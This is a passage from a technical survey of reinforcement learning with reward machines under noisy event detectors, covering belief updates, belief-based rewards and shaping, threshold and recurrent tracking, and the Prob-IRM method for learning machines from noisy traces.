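Here, $E$ is the largest number of relevant labels in any machine state. The diameter $D$ measures how long it takes to get from one combination of environment and machine state to another. The term $O^2A$ comes from learning the environment, and $Q^2E$ from learning the machine's probabilities. If the coffee task restarted after every delivery, with 108 cells, four actions, four machine states and three relevant labels, $O^2A$ would be 46,656 and $Q^2E$ would be 48. As long as the agent can see the machine's state, learning the probabilities adds almost nothing to the bound.

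### What learning the machine adds

The agent needs more experience when it must also discover the states. In the coffee task, an agent that knows the structure of the four-state machine only has to estimate the probability that a delivery earns a reward. The L\*-based learner also has to find out which histories lead to the same state. If coffee, the office and decorations are the only labels, its table needs reward frequencies for at least 41 different sequences, some of which require a delivery that earns no reward. One trace can contribute to several of these frequencies, but the agent first has to learn how to produce each sequence.

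The regret bounds don't cover this case. Bourel and colleagues point out that reward machines are easier to learn than regular decision processes because the agent sees the machine's state. The automaton in a regular decision process is hidden, and they describe the first polynomial bound for learning these processes online as prohibitively large. Dohmen and colleagues' convergence theorem doesn't bound the number of episodes.

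Lin and Zhang show that an agent can at least separate the two problems by exploring without any reward and later computing a nearly optimal policy for any history-dependent reward, provided it has a good enough planning method. Up to constants and logarithms, the main term for the number of exploration episodes is $O^5A^3H^2G^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $G$ is the largest expected reward for any episode and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss. For the 4×4 warehouse, with $G = 1$ and a loss of 0.1, this comes to nearly 2 trillion episodes. The guarantee covers every reward, so a learner that only has to handle small reward machines might need far fewer.

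### When the event labels are also wrong

The L\*-based learner models detector errors as part of the task. Suppose 10% of cups are weak and each coffee detection independently has a 10% chance of being false. A reported coffee followed by the office then earns a reward with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$.

The learner's estimate of 0.81 correctly predicts the first delivery, but the two causes have different consequences. A delivery of weak coffee ends the task. After a false detection, the robot has delivered nothing and can still earn the reward. The same label and reward can therefore lead to two different task states, so the task no longer looks reward-deterministic. The chance that the next apparent delivery earns a reward depends on how many have already failed:

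| Unpaid deliveries so far | Chance that the next one earns a reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81% |
| 1 | 43% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% |

The learner would need a new state for every additional failure, as in the example of the coffee that goes cold. With limited data, it would add only the first few of these states. The resulting machine could predict the recorded rewards well, but it would describe a task in which the robot's chances gradually run out.

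Missed detections can also create extra states, because an office visit without a coffee label then occasionally earns a reward. The test Tappler and colleagues use is especially sensitive to this. Once two cells have enough data, the test treats them as different if an output appears in one and never in the other, however rare that output is, so a single missed coffee can split one state into two.

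## Tracking the machine's state when event detectors are unreliable

An agent with the correct reward machine for the coffee task can still lose track of its progress if its detectors are unreliable. For example, a false coffee report can send it to the office empty-handed. Li and colleagues show that when only the detectors are unreliable, the problem is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent never sees part of the state. The hidden part includes the machine's state, so the agent needs a belief, which assigns a probability to each machine state.

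### The belief update

Let $z_t$ be the detectors' readings at step $t$. To be in state $u'$ after this step, the machine must have been in some state $u$ and read a label $\ell$ that leads from $u$ to $u'$. The exact belief adds up the probabilities of all such pairs:

$$b_t(u') = \sum_{u,\,\ell:\ \delta(u,\ell)=u'} P(u_{t-1}=u \mid z_{0:t})\; P(\ell_t=\ell \mid u_{t-1}=u,\, z_{0:t}).$$

Both factors depend on every reading so far, which makes them hard to compute. The usual shortcut replaces the first with the previous belief and the second with the probability of the label given the current reading alone:

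$$b_t(u') = \sum_{u,\,\ell:\ \delta(u,\ell)=u'} b_{t-1}(u)\; P(\ell \mid z_t).$$

Li and colleagues call this independent belief updating. Parac and colleagues also use it, and give an example in which an agent starts at (4,6), moves left to the coffee machine at (3,6) and then keeps pushing against the wall. The coffee and office detectors have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99, and there are no decorations.

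| Step | Cell | Coffee detector | No coffee ($u_0$) | Has coffee ($u_1$) | Delivered ($u_A$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4,6) | Silent | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 |
| 1 | (3,6) | Fires | 0.3486 | 0.6513 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | (3,6) | Fires | 0.1215 | 0.8783 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | (3,6) | Fires | 0.0424 | 0.9573 | 0.0003 |

At step 1, the detection gives a 0.6513 probability of coffee. Nearly all of the belief is in $u_0$, so about 65% of it moves to $u_1$, which is sensible. At each of steps 2 and 3, the same share of the belief remaining in $u_0$ moves to $u_1$, so the belief in "has coffee" climbs to 0.96 although the agent has not moved.

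### Why the belief rises without new information

The shortcut gets the second factor of the exact formula wrong. If the agent has no coffee after its first step in the cell, the cell contains no coffee machine, so another step there cannot provide coffee. The correct probability of the label {coffee} given $u_0$ is therefore zero. The shortcut uses 0.6513 because it ignores the reward machine's previous state.

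Dropping the current reading from the first factor also prevents later readings from correcting earlier ones. Suppose the detector's errors are independent, and it fires once in the cell but does not fire the next time. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, the two readings cancel out, and the probability that the cell has a coffee machine returns to its prior of 2/108, or about 0.02. The shortcut leaves the belief in $u_1$ at 0.65, because no label leads from "has coffee" back to "no coffee".

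The belief in "has coffee" rises over time even when the detector reports no coffee, because each such reading leaves a probability of about 0.00019 that coffee is present. After 500 steps in one empty corner, the belief reaches about 9%.

One remedy is to model how often a repeated reading copies the previous one. *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (2014) does this for robots that recognise objects, by mixing a model in which readings are independent with one in which they depend on earlier readings. In the coffee example, if the second reading has a 50% chance of being a copy, two detections give a probability of 0.79, compared with 0.65 if the second is certain to be a copy and 0.995 if the readings are independent.

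### Whether rereading a detector pays

Whether the wrong belief also creates a wrong incentive depends on where the agent's reward comes from. Parac and colleagues compute it from the belief, as the expected reward of the machine's transitions. For a machine that pays 1 for success and −1 for failure, this simplifies to

$$r_t = \big[b_t(u_A) - b_{t-1}(u_A)\big] - \big[b_t(u_R) - b_{t-1}(u_R)\big].$$

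Rereading the coffee detector gives almost no immediate reward because it hardly changes the belief in $u_A$, but it raises the later reward for reaching the office. If the office detector is perfect, an agent that leaves after one coffee detection receives 0.651 on arrival. With two extra readings it receives 0.958, or 0.939 after discounting the two extra steps at 0.99. Rereading three times is best, with a discounted value of 0.956. If the coffee detector always makes the same mistake in that cell, the true chance of a successful delivery is still 0.651 after the extra readings.

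The office detector can reward the agent more directly. Suppose the agent has coffee, and this detector, with an accuracy of 0.99, fires repeatedly in a cell without an office. The belief in $u_A$ rises to 0.48 and then to 0.73, and the agent collects the same amount in reward. A real delivery would have ended the episode at the first step, so the agent can't be at the office if the episode continues, but the update does not use this fact.

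Exact Bayesian updating removes the incentive. If the agent has a belief of 0.651 and detector errors are independent, rereading the detector has a 64.8% chance of giving a second detection, which raises the probability of coffee to 0.995, and a 35.2% chance of giving no detection, which lowers it to 0.019. The average is still 0.651. Under the shortcut, the two results are 0.878 and 0.651, which average 0.80, so the agent expects to gain 0.15 in belief by standing still. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) call a learning process unriggable if no choice of actions can change its expected result. They prove that a process is unriggable if it only learns facts about the environment, such as whether a cell contains a coffee machine.

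Parac and colleagues saw little harm from the overcounting in their experiments, as one would expect if their simulated detectors err independently at each step. A false detection then rarely repeats, so an agent that lingers where the detector keeps firing usually does have coffee, and it loses only a few steps. Errors that repeat are more dangerous. When the researchers replaced the simulated detectors with trained classifiers, even the agent with the handwritten machine converged to suboptimal performance, though the classifiers' low accuracy for the office and decorations may also explain this.

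False detections can also end an episode too early, because the algorithm stops once the belief in the two end states reaches 0.5. At a sensor confidence of 0.8, one coffee detection followed by one office detection gives a belief in $u_A$ of about $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, whether or not the detections are real. In the coffee task with all detectors noisy, the handwritten machine did worse than a learned one because the belief in $u_A$ grew more slowly in the learned machine, so the true machine is not always the best one for an agent that tracks its state this way.

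Using the true reward during training avoids rewarding the agent merely for believing that it has completed the task. Hatanaka, Yamashina and Matsubara (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning of Action and Query Policies with LTL Instructions*, do this for tasks written in temporal logic. Their agent receives a reward only if it has completed the task according to both the true events and one of the possibilities in its belief. It also learns a separate policy for when to query the detector, because unnecessary queries can add to its uncertainty about the task.

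### Shaping over beliefs

Shaping gives an agent extra rewards for progress. The potential-based version assigns a potential $\Phi$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Parac and colleagues extend it to beliefs by taking the average potential:

$$\tilde\Phi(b) = \sum_u b(u)\,\Phi(u), \qquad r^{\text{shape}}_t = \gamma\,\tilde\Phi(b_t) - \tilde\Phi(b_{t-1}).$$

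The potential of a state is the number of machine states minus the shortest distance to $u_A$. In the coffee machine, this gives 3 for $u_0$, 3 for $u_1$ and 4 for $u_A$. In their example, the agent goes from certainty in $u_0$ to equal belief in $u_1$ and $u_A$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shaping reward is

$$0.9 \times (0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 4) - 3 = 0.15.$$

The states $u_0$ and $u_1$ have the same potential because a label with both coffee and office leads straight from $u_0$ to $u_A$. Fetching coffee therefore earns the same shaping reward as standing still, −0.3. On maps where coffee and office never share a cell, one could remove that edge, which would lower the potential of $u_0$ to 2 and raise the shaping reward for fetching coffee to $0.9 \times 3 - 2 = 0.7$.

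Unlike the belief reward, shaping gives the agent no net gain from rereading. Suppose that "has coffee" has a potential of 1, every other state has 0, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The agent receives shaping rewards of 0.218 and 0.070 for two extra readings. It then loses 0.958 when it delivers the coffee and the potential drops to zero. The discounted total is −0.651, the same as without the extra readings. The cancellation requires the potential to end at the same value in every episode.

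*Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022) shows that adding a potential that depends on the exact belief leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version for potentials that depend on the agent's whole history. That version also covers overcounted beliefs, since even a wrong belief is a function of the history. In Parac and colleagues' coffee experiments, shaping sped up learning and slightly raised the final returns.

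### Thresholding, independent updates and recurrent prediction

Li and colleagues compare independent updating with two alternatives. Thresholding, which they call the naive method, assumes an event occurred if its probability is high enough and then follows the machine as usual. Temporal dependency modelling trains a recurrent neural network to predict the machine's state directly from the history.

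| Method | Needs | Gives the right belief if |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholding | A yes or no for each event | No wrong label changes the machine's state |
| Independent updates | A probability for each label | Given the readings, labels at different steps are independent, and later readings say nothing about earlier labels |
| Recurrent prediction | Training histories with the true machine states | The network has learned the correct probabilities for the histories the agent produces |

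Li and colleagues also examine whether each method would be exact with an ideal detector model. All three would be if the agent can observe the full environment state, because the model would report every event correctly. If the agent cannot, only recurrent prediction can always be exact. Their counterexample for independent updates is an environment with two equally likely hidden states, where an event happens in only one of them. After an uninformative observation, the belief that the event has happened should be 0.5. If the next observation reveals that the environment is in the state without the event, the belief should fall to 0, but the machine has no transition back, so independent updates cannot lower it.

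This test concerns ideal models, so a method that passes it may still fail with real detectors. Thresholding and independent updates both mislead the robot in the gold-mining task, even though the task is fully observable. Li and colleagues tested the methods on this task and three harder ones. In Traffic Light, the agent drives to collect a package and return home. It receives a delayed penalty for running a red light, and it cannot see the light when reversing. In Kitchen, the agent must make sure that three chores are done before leaving the house, but it cannot see their state from outside the kitchen. In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car is told a colour and must touch the pillar of that colour, then enter a portal.

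| Environment | Thresholding | Independent updates | Recurrent prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | Digs up worthless pyrite in a cell rated 60% likely to hold gold, then heads for the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several cells before delivering |
| Traffic Light | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and finishes the chores | Stays outside | Enters and finishes the chores |
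| Colour Matching | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The agent in Kitchen stays outside because of the same overcounting as at the coffee machine. Each chore has a 1/3 chance of being done at the start, and independent updates count that chance again at every step. After ten steps outside, the agent believes that each chore has been done with probability $1-(2/3)^{10} \approx 0.98$, which gives 95% for all three, when the true probability is 1/27, or about 4%. Thresholding works here only by luck, because it rounds 1/3 down to "not done", which sends the agent inside to look. In Traffic Light, the same rounding makes the agent ignore the risk of a red light, because the light is red less than half the time.

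These agents trained on true rewards, so they received no reward for holding wrong beliefs. A wrong belief can still distort the agent's value estimates. In Gold Mining, the robot estimates an action's value by averaging over machine states, weighted by its belief. Digging again raises the weight of "has gold", which raises the estimate even though the robot's actual chance of a reward is the same.

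In all four environments, recurrent prediction performed almost as well as an agent with access to the true labels. It also predicted the machine's state most accurately on 100 test episodes. An agent with a recurrent policy but no machine made little progress in any environment. In Colour Matching, agents using the other two methods succeeded despite less accurate beliefs about the machine's state, so good performance does not show that the tracking is accurate. These agents learned to move close to a pillar, where the detector was less uncertain.

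Recurrent prediction has an advantage, but it requires labelled training data. In the three harder environments, Li and colleagues trained the networks for all three methods on 2,000 episodes with true labels and machine states. For Traffic Light and Kitchen, they kept training them on new labelled data while the agent learned. In Gold Mining, they used a handwritten rule instead of a recurrent network, and it updates the belief only the first time the robot digs in a cell. The recurrent network also predicts the states of one specific machine, so an agent that is still learning its machine would have to retrain the network every time the machine changed.

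Thresholding and independent updates need only event labels, which a general-purpose model can supply. In Traffic Light, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, a vision-language model, to label images without any training on the task. Both methods tracked the machine's state nearly as accurately with these labels as with those from a network trained on true labels.

### Why a threshold can fail completely

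A detector that only fires or stays silent produces just two probabilities for a given event, so no threshold can remove some false detections while keeping most of the real ones. In the coffee experiment of Parac and colleagues, with all detectors noisy, an event had a probability of 0.8 when its detector fired and close to zero when it stayed silent. Any threshold between these values reproduces the detector's raw output, and any threshold above 0.8 rejects all events. This is why a threshold of 0.7 worked and one of 0.9 left the learner with nothing to learn from.

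The threshold at which reports go from all accepted to all rejected also differs between events. A threshold of 0.5 would accept every coffee report from the 99% accurate detectors but reject every office report, so the machine could never reach $u_A$. With a classifier that outputs many different scores, raising the threshold would gradually reduce false detections and increase missed events.

Beliefs and a well-chosen threshold both performed well on this task, so the experiment does not show that beliefs lead to better behaviour. The advantage of using beliefs is not having to choose a threshold.

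### Using which events can occur together

Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, improve the update with knowledge about which labels are possible. In their system, a language model writes the reward machine from a description of the task, and a vision-language model acts as the detector by labelling images. The new update is

$$b_t(u') \propto \sum_{u,\,\ell:\ \delta(u,\ell)=u'} b_{t-1}(u)\; P(\ell \mid u)\; P(z_t \mid \ell),$$

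where $P(\ell \mid u)$ is a prior for each label in machine state $u$, and $P(z_t \mid \ell)$ follows from the detector's rates of true and false detections. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1.

The worked example is an 8×8 grid with six objects, a circle and a triangle in each of three colours. The agent must reach a red object. Every object has both a colour and a shape, so the prior assigns zero probability to "red" without a shape. The detector reports each property 90% of the time when it is present and 5% of the time when it is absent. If it reports only "red", the belief in the starting state remains at 0.94. If it reports "red" and "circle", the belief in the accepting state rises to 0.84. Applying Bayes' rule to "red" alone would give the accepting state a probability of 0.37 in both cases.

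Because the prior depends on the machine's state, later readings can also lower the belief in a state. For example, if a state implies that a drawer is unlocked, repeated readings of "locked" count against it. But the update still treats each step's label as a new draw given the machine's state. If the detector made the same red-only error at every step and the prior were the same in both states, the belief in the accepting state would pass one half after about 11 steps.

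Parac, Ardon and colleagues tested the update on a simulated robot arm that operates a drawer, a window, their locks and a cube. The table shows average success rates over five runs.

| Task | Labels taken as correct | Independent updates | Update with prior | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
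| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These gains do not come from the prior alone, because the agents in the first two columns also used simpler machines, without the extra states that record, for instance, whether a lock is open. The low score for closing and locking is also partly due to the learning algorithm, since the agent reached 0.92 from the same labels with a different one. In the paper's two other environments, where the labels were already reliable, all the tracking methods did about equally well.

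A test with artificial noise is a cleaner comparison because all three methods used the same machine. The agent had to visit all six objects on the grid in a certain colour order. When 2% of the labels for each property were wrong, it succeeded in 79% of episodes with the prior and in 55% when it took the labels as correct. Independent updates, which ignore the task's structure, did worse than taking the labels as correct. The agent never succeeded with them because its belief spread over too many states. At 5% noise, the success rates were 52% with the prior, 16% when the agent took the labels as correct, and 0% with independent updates.

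The update with the prior requires the detector's error rates, which Parac, Ardon and colleagues estimate from trajectories with true labels. On the same task, assuming half the true error rate did no harm. Assuming double the true error rate lowered the success rate by only two percentage points at 2% noise, but at 5% noise the belief became too vague to learn from, and the success rate fell from 52% to zero.

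## Learning a machine that may leave some traces unexplained

ISA fails on noisy labels because its machine has to fit every trace, including the corrupted ones. Prob-IRM (Probabilistic Induction of Reward Machines) drops this requirement. It assigns each example a penalty for being left unexplained, then looks for a short machine with a low total penalty. The version described here, published by Parac and colleagues in 2026, also uses examples taken from earlier machines, unlike the 2024 version.

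### Turning noisy traces into weighted examples

Prob-IRM learns its machines with ILASP, the same logic-programming system that ISA uses. ILASP needs definite labels, so Prob-IRM draws ten definite traces from each noisy trace. At every step, it includes each event with the probability given in the noisy trace. It then compresses the result as ISA does.

Suppose only the coffee detector is noisy, with a sensor confidence of 0.8. If it reports coffee once during a delivery, the probability of coffee is 0.8, so about eight of the ten sampled traces are {coffee}, {office} and the other two are just {office}. All ten count as goal traces, because Prob-IRM assumes the agent always knows how an episode ended. Prob-IRM also adds the beginnings of goal and dead-end traces, such as {coffee}, as incomplete examples, which discourage machines that accept too early.

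Identical traces with the same outcome become a single example with the penalty

$$\text{penalty} \propto \frac{k + w\,k_{\text{RM}}}{n_c}.$$

Here, $k$ is the number of times the trace was sampled and $n_c$ is the number of examples with the same outcome (goal, dead end or incomplete). $k_{\text{RM}}$ counts copies generated from the previous machine, which have a lower weight $w$ of 0.25. Prob-IRM scales the penalties to a fixed total, the penalty budget, which is 3,200 by default. Dividing by $n_c$ gives each outcome roughly the same share of the budget, however rare it is.

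Prob-IRM discards examples with a penalty below 2. If the three outcomes share the default budget equally, a sampled trace must make up at least about 0.2% of the examples with its outcome to have any influence.

### The score, worked on three episodes

ILASP returns the machine with the lowest score, which is its length plus the penalties of the examples it leaves unexplained:

$$\text{score} = \text{length} + \sum_{\text{unexplained examples}} \text{penalty}.$$

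Law, Russo and Broda (2018) introduced this score for ILASP in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*. In one of their tests of Prob-IRM, Parac and colleagues counted a machine's length as 2 for each edge plus 1 for each condition on that edge, so an edge whose only condition is coffee adds 3 to the length.

Suppose the agent has completed three episodes. In one, it delivered coffee. In another, it reached the office without coffee and ran out of time. In the third, it did the same, but the detector falsely reported coffee on the way. With a budget of 100 split between the two outcomes, and no previous machine, the examples are as follows.

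| Sampled trace | Outcome | Copies | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| {coffee}, {office} | Goal | 8 | 40 |
| {office} | Goal | 2 | 10 |
| {coffee} | Incomplete | 8 | 14 |
| {office} | Incomplete | 12 | 21 |
| {coffee}, {office} | Incomplete | 8 | 14 |

No machine can explain all five examples, because two label sequences each appear with both outcomes. An exact learner would fail here. A tolerant learner compares scores:

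- A machine with no edges leaves both goal examples unexplained and scores 50.
- A machine that accepts any visit to the office scores 3 + 21 + 14 = 38.
- The correct machine, which requires coffee and then the office, scores 6 + 10 + 14 = 30.

The learner selects the correct machine despite the false detection. The class weights help because only one of the three episodes succeeded. If every sampled trace had the same weight, the eight goal copies of {coffee}, {office} would have only the same total weight as the eight incomplete ones.

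### When another edge is worth its cost

On some OfficeWorld maps, a coffee machine and the office share a cell. An agent that enters this cell completes the task in one step, which produces the goal trace {coffee, office}. The two-edge machine above doesn't accept this trace, since it only moves to "has coffee".

Accepting it takes another edge, from the initial state straight to $u_A$, with two conditions. This edge costs 4. The existing coffee edge also needs the condition "no office", so that the machine remains deterministic, which costs 1 more. (This assumes that each edge must name at least one event that has to occur, a restriction Furelos-Blanco and colleagues used in their experiments.) The additions cost 5 in total, so the result depends on the penalty of the trace:

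| Penalty of {coffee, office} | Extra score without the edge | Extra score with the edge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5 | Leave the trace unexplained |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | Add the edge |

With the default budget and three outcomes, goal traces have a combined penalty of about 1,067, so the edge is worth adding if at least one in about 200 goal examples is of this kind. With a budget of 100, at least about one in seven would need to be of this kind.

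The learner applies the same test to traces that contain errors. If a detector makes the same mistake often enough, and no trace that occurs more often contradicts it, an edge that encodes the mistake will explain enough traces to justify adding it. The budget therefore sets how common a pattern must be before it enters the machine, whether or not the pattern is real.

### How the solver decides what to give up

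*Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* (Law, 2021) describes how recent versions of ILASP find the lowest-scoring set of rules without trying every set. In each round, the solver computes the lowest-scoring candidate under the constraints found so far, then looks for an example that the candidate fails to explain and whose penalty is not yet included in its score. From that example, it derives a constraint that any candidate must meet to explain the example.

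On the coffee task, the solver might start with a machine that has no edges. This machine doesn't explain the delivery, so the solver adds the constraint that some edge must lead into $u_A$. The next candidate must either contain such an edge or incur the penalty for leaving the delivery unexplained. When the solver finds no more unexplained examples whose penalties it hasn't counted, the current candidate has the lowest possible score. Law proves that this procedure returns an optimal solution if any solution exists. The solver also passes constraints on to similar examples, which saves time when many examples are noisy.

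In experiments by Law and colleagues, ILASP was over 90% accurate at recognising a property of small graphs when 20% of the training examples had the wrong verdict. When learning a traveller's preferences, it was still over 90% accurate with 20% of examples wrong, and just under 80% accurate with 40% wrong. The solver took longer as noise increased. These experiments tested wrong verdicts, whereas Prob-IRM uses the same tolerance to discard traces whose events are wrong.

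### Why the number of states is fixed in advance

ISA finds the smallest automaton by adding a state whenever the solver finds that no automaton of the current size fits. If unexplained traces incur only finite penalties, even a machine with no edges is a valid solution. The solver would therefore always find a solution at the initial size, and this procedure would never add a state.

Prob-IRM therefore gives the solver ten states from the start. The learned machine may use fewer, and because the score penalizes each edge, it favors machines with fewer states. Starting with ten states makes the search larger. If the ten include the two end states, an edge could connect 72 pairs of states, compared with 6 for a machine with four states. Many of the possible machines also differ only in how their states are numbered, so Prob-IRM requires the machine to use the lowest numbers available.

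### Examples from the previous machine

An agent that has learned to deliver coffee stops going to the office without it. The incomplete trace {office} becomes rare, and the penalty for leaving it unexplained shrinks as successful traces and their prefixes accumulate. Eventually, the learner could drop the coffee requirement because few examples support it. Exact learners avoid this problem because they must fit every recorded counterexample, however old or rare.

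Parac and colleagues solve it by generating examples from the current machine. Prob-IRM lists every path from the initial state to an end state, takes every subsequence of the conditions along each path, and turns each subsequence into a trace with as few events as possible. The machine then determines the outcome of each trace. For the path "coffee, then office", this gives

- {coffee}, {office} as a goal trace,
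- {coffee} as an incomplete trace,
- {office} as an incomplete trace.

The last of these preserves the coffee requirement even if the agent never again arrives without coffee.

The researchers tested this technique on RGBC, the task of touching balls of four colours in order, at a confidence of 0.8. The agent learned substantially faster with the generated examples than without them. The examples contain no new evidence about the task, and they reinforce the current machine's mistakes if it is wrong, which is a reason to give them less weight than observed traces. Their number also grows quickly with the length of the path. A path with $n$ conditions has $2^n - 1$ subsequences, so four conditions produce 15 traces and eight would produce 255.

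### When to learn a new machine

A single contradictory trace is enough to make ISA relearn. With noisy labels, such traces are unavoidable, so Prob-IRM measures how well the machine predicts outcomes on average. At the end of each episode, it takes the belief $b$ that the machine assigned to the outcome that actually occurred, and computes the cross-entropy error

$$\text{error} = -\ln b.$$

For an incomplete episode, $b$ is the belief that the machine is in neither end state. Prob-IRM learns a new machine when the average error since the last update exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a belief of about 55% in the correct outcome.

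Suppose we have the correct coffee machine at a confidence of 0.8, and only the coffee detector is noisy. After a delivery with one coffee detection, the belief in success is about 0.8, which gives an error of 0.22. If the detector misses the coffee, the belief might be only 0.002, which gives an error of 6.2. The detector misses about one coffee in 213, so the average error is about 0.25, and occasional missed detections don't trigger relearning.

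The threshold is less suitable for tasks with several noisy detectors. After three required events, each detected with a confidence of 0.8, a correct machine has a belief of only $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$ in success. The error is 0.67, so a run of successful episodes could trigger unnecessary relearning.

Two further rules limit how often Prob-IRM replaces its machine, since the agent must learn its policy from scratch after each replacement. Prob-IRM waits for a minimum number of episodes after each update before it can relearn the machine, and it keeps the current machine unless the new one scores better on the current examples.

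Parac and colleagues tested thresholds from 0 to 2 on CoffeeMail, a task where the agent relearns several times. A threshold of 0 triggers relearning at every opportunity. The choice of threshold made little difference. They attribute this to the comparison of scores, which prevents unnecessary replacements.

### Results on the benchmark

The main comparison uses the six OfficeWorld and WaterWorld tasks on which ISA struggled with noise. The table compares Prob-IRM with an agent given a correct handwritten machine and with recurrent PPO, which uses a recurrent network as memory instead of a machine.

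| Task | Prob-IRM | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Matches the handwritten machine at every confidence level, but learns more slowly | Never completes the task consistently |
| CoffeeMail | Comparable to the handwritten machine at every level | Fails |
| VisitABCD | Completes the task consistently at 1.0 and 0.9, does worse at 0.8 | Fails at every level |
| RGB | Close to the handwritten machine at every level | Learns much more slowly |
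| RG-B | Matches the handwritten machine in speed and final return | Learns more slowly but solves the task |
| RGBC | Solves the task at every level | Makes no progress |

The weaker result on VisitABCD at 0.8 comes from one particularly difficult run. Each OfficeWorld average covers only five sets of maps, and a single bad run has a large effect, so the true size of the drop is uncertain.

Prob-IRM's lead over recurrent PPO is weak evidence that it handles noise better, because recurrent PPO failed on four of the six tasks even with perfect detectors. The lead mainly shows that an explicit machine helps when the agent gets a reward only at the end of a long sequence. The recurrent network may also have been too small. Its memory had 32 units, the largest size the researchers tried, and they chose the settings for all tasks by tuning on Coffee. ISA is a better comparison for judging the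 effect of noise, since it also learns a machine and performed well on most tasks until the labels became noisy.

Prob-IRM also solved Coffee when all three relevant detectors were noisy.

### Budget, class weights and trained detectors

The researchers varied the penalty budget on CoffeeMail. With budgets of 100 and 200, Prob-IRM learned machines that were too simple to solve the task reliably, because the correct machine is long relative to those budgets. It needs at least five edges to track coffee, mail and delivery, and four to detect a broken decoration, one from each unfinished state. Each of these nine edges adds at least 3 to the machine's length, so the total is at least 27, which is more than a quarter of a budget of 100 but less than 1% of the default 3,200.

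Higher budgets gave better performance but more variation between runs. Parac and colleagues chose 3,200 because the solver consistently finished within its 60-minute limit. (They call it the smallest budget for which this is true. A larger budget should make the search harder, so they may mean the largest.)

Class weights made learning faster and more stable on Coffee. An untrained agent breaks decorations more often than it delivers coffee, so without the weights, the first machine included only the rule against breaking decorations. The agent then broke fewer decorations, so deliveries made up a larger share of the examples and the learner eventually found the rest of the task. With the weights, the learner didn't have to wait for the mix of examples to change.

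Law and colleagues had faced an extreme case of the same problem in video data. They wanted to learn rules for when two people start or stop meeting, but a meeting started or stopped at only 22 of 24,530 time points. They gave each of these 22 examples a penalty of 100 because they expected that, with a penalty of 1, ILASP would treat them all as noise and return no rules.

Class weights correct for imbalance between the three outcomes, but not between different ways of reaching the same outcome. The penalty for leaving a rare route to the goal unexplained, such as one through the cell with both coffee and the office, is still low.

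When trained classifiers replaced the simulated sensors on the Coffee task, Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than the agent with the handwritten machine, although neither performed well. Most of the loss in performance therefore seems to come from acting on poor labels rather than from learning the wrong machine.

### Longer tasks

Task length had a clearer effect. The researchers varied the length of the sequence of places required in VisitABCD, with a confidence of 0.8. Performance was high for sequences of up to three places, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. They attribute this to error-free goal traces becoming exponentially rarer as the task gets longer.

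Sampling adds to this problem. Suppose that all the detectors are noisy and the agent visits every place correctly, with one detection at each. Each sampled trace still omits each place with a probability of 0.2, so the share of sampled traces that contain the whole sequence is

| Places in the sequence | Sampled traces with every place |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 5 | 33% |

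When the task has five places, the correct machine leaves two thirds of the goal examples unexplained. The complete sequence is still four times as common as any particular sequence with one place missing, so the data still contain the correct pattern. But the correct machine's score is now much closer to those of simpler machines. The learner may not account for the whole decline, because longer tasks are also harder to explore and give the agent more chances to lose track of the machine's state.

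### How much time the solver takes

The table shows the average share of total training time that ILASP used, along with the highest share in any run at a confidence of 0.8.

| Task | Average at 1.0 | Average at 0.9 | Average at 0.8 | Highest at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| CoffeeMail | 0.02% | 0.21% | 0.31% | 0.96% |
| VisitABCD | 0.18% | 1.75% | 27.14% | 75.42% |
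| RGB | 0.05% | 0.23% | 2.40% | 7.10% |
| RG-B | 1.38% | 0.53% | 0.56% | 2.23% |
| RGBC | 3.90% | 2.99% | 5.83% | 30.66% |

Parac and colleagues conclude that the solver's share of training generally rises with noise and task complexity. On RG-B, however, the share was highest with perfect detectors. The solver adds little to training on most tasks, but on VisitABCD its average share rose from under 2% to 27% when the confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.8.

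The researchers give two reasons for the increase. Examples accumulate during training, which makes each search larger. ILASP also guarantees the lowest score by raising a limit on the score step by step until it finds a solution. With noisier data, even the best machine leaves more examples unexplained, so ILASP needs more steps.

### Why Prob-IRM may never settle

On clean data, ISA eventually stops relearning because each counterexample permanently rules out an automaton. Prob-IRM has no such guarantee, because it can return to a rejected machine if the penalties have changed enough to make the contradictory trace worth ignoring.

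Parac and colleagues show with a small example that this can go on forever, even with perfect detectors. An agent stands between two places, A and B, and can only move left or right. Reaching either place completes the task. The correct machine has one edge for A and one for B. The penalty budget is 10.

The table gives the score of each possible machine if each edge adds 5 to the score. The counts include only the episode that produced the first machine and later episodes that contradicted the machine in use. The penalties are rounded because ILASP uses whole numbers.

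| Episodes counted (A, B) | Penalties (A, B) | Accepts only A | Accepts only B | Accepts both | No edges | Machine in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 10, 0 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 10 | Only A |
| 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Only A |
| 1, 2 | 3, 7 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 10 | Only B |
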